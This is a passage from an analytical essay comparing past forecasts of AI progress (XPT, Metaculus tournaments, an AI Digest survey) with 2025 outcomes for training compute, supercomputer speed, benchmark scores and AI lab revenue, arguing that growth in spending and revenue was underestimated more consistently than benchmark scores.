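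FRI's released forecasts can be used to test directly whether low spending forecasts caused low benchmark forecasts. If they did, people who expected more spending should also have expected higher scores. If the two are unrelated among people who answered both kinds of question, correcting one would probably have left the other unchanged.

### Two Metaculus tournaments

An earlier tournament seems at first to contradict the XPT results. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores, as in the XPT, but overestimated progress in computing and the number of new research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, though that result was consistent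 with no bias.

The measures were quite different from the cost of a training run. The computing questions covered how many operations per second a dollar spent on graphics processors buys, and the total speed of the TOP500, a public ranking of supercomputers. As Prieto points out, those machines mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest don't have graphics processors. The economic questions covered the market value of certain technology companies and the weight of information technology in the S&P 500 share index. Share prices depend on interest rates and investors' mood, so they can fall while a company spends more on AI.

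Only the question on chips closely resembles one in the XPT, Question 47, on which the XPT's superforecasters made the opposite mistake and were too pessimistic. Outdated prices explain much of the XPT error, so the two results don't show a general tendency in forecasts of hardware prices. Most of the Metaculus questions also closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT, when the boom in AI spending had hardly begun.

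A later Metaculus project gives a better test because its forecasters predicted both supercomputer speed and AI training compute. Metaculus worked with Our World in Data, a website of long-run statistics, to collect forecasts for 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years after 2022. The forecasters were members of the public and a smaller group of "Pro Forecasters" chosen for their accuracy. Their medians for 2025 were too high for one measure and too low for the other.

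| Quantity in 2025 | Pro median | Public median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest AI training run, in FLOP | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | about 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |
| Fastest supercomputer, in operations per second | 4.1 × 10¹⁸ | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |

The Pro Forecasters' median was too low by a factor of 17 for training compute and too high by a factor of more than two for supercomputers. The public's median was too low by a factor of nearly eight for training compute and too high by a factor of 2.5 for supercomputers. Both medians for training compute would still be too low by a factor of three or more if Grok 4 used only 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the lower figure that allows for inefficient reinforcement learning. Results on the supercomputer questions in the earlier tournament therefore don't show how well people forecast AI training.

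The same forecasters expected the largest training run of 2023 to use 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP (Pro) or 1.3 × 10²⁵ (public), but GPT-4 had already used about 2 × 10²⁵. They expected compute to grow a little more than twofold a year between 2023 and 2025, much faster than the 29% a year implied by the XPT superforecasters' long-run forecasts. Starting from GPT-4's true level, even the faster rate would have given only about 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, so they underestimated growth as well as the starting level.

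### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a more recent survey that covered both money and benchmarks. At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, it asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. They tended to expect advanced AI much sooner than the XPT's superforecasters did. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, while the superforecasters' median date for a weaker kind of advanced AI was 2060. Epoch AI reviewed the survey's results.

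The table compares the median forecasts with the outcomes. For scores out of 100%, the last column divides the actual odds by the forecast odds, which makes errors near 100% more comparable with errors in revenue. A figure above 1 means the forecast was too low.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome relative to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
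| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 0.58 |
| Cybench (computer security tasks) | 62% | 82% | 2.8 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 1.8 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 1.03 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.9 |

Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks, and calls the low revenue forecast the most striking result. The contrast is less clear when errors are measured in odds, because the revenue error was about as large as the OSWorld error and smaller than the Cybench error. But the benchmark errors went in both directions and two of the five were tiny, so they don't show the consistent underestimation seen in the XPT.

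The revenue question asked about annualised revenue (the latest rate of sales scaled up to a year). Revenue is not itself an input to AI progress, but it helps to pay for training, and like spending it can grow many times over without reaching a ceiling. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the true total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. The outdated figure accounts for roughly half of the error, measured in orders of magnitude. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents were extrapolating two- or threefold growth.

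These respondents underestimated revenue by nearly half, even though they were forecasting only about a year ahead. Low expectations of AI might explain some of the XPT's errors, but they can't explain this one, because these respondents were far more optimistic about AI progress than the superforecasters. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when the result was about 0.6%.
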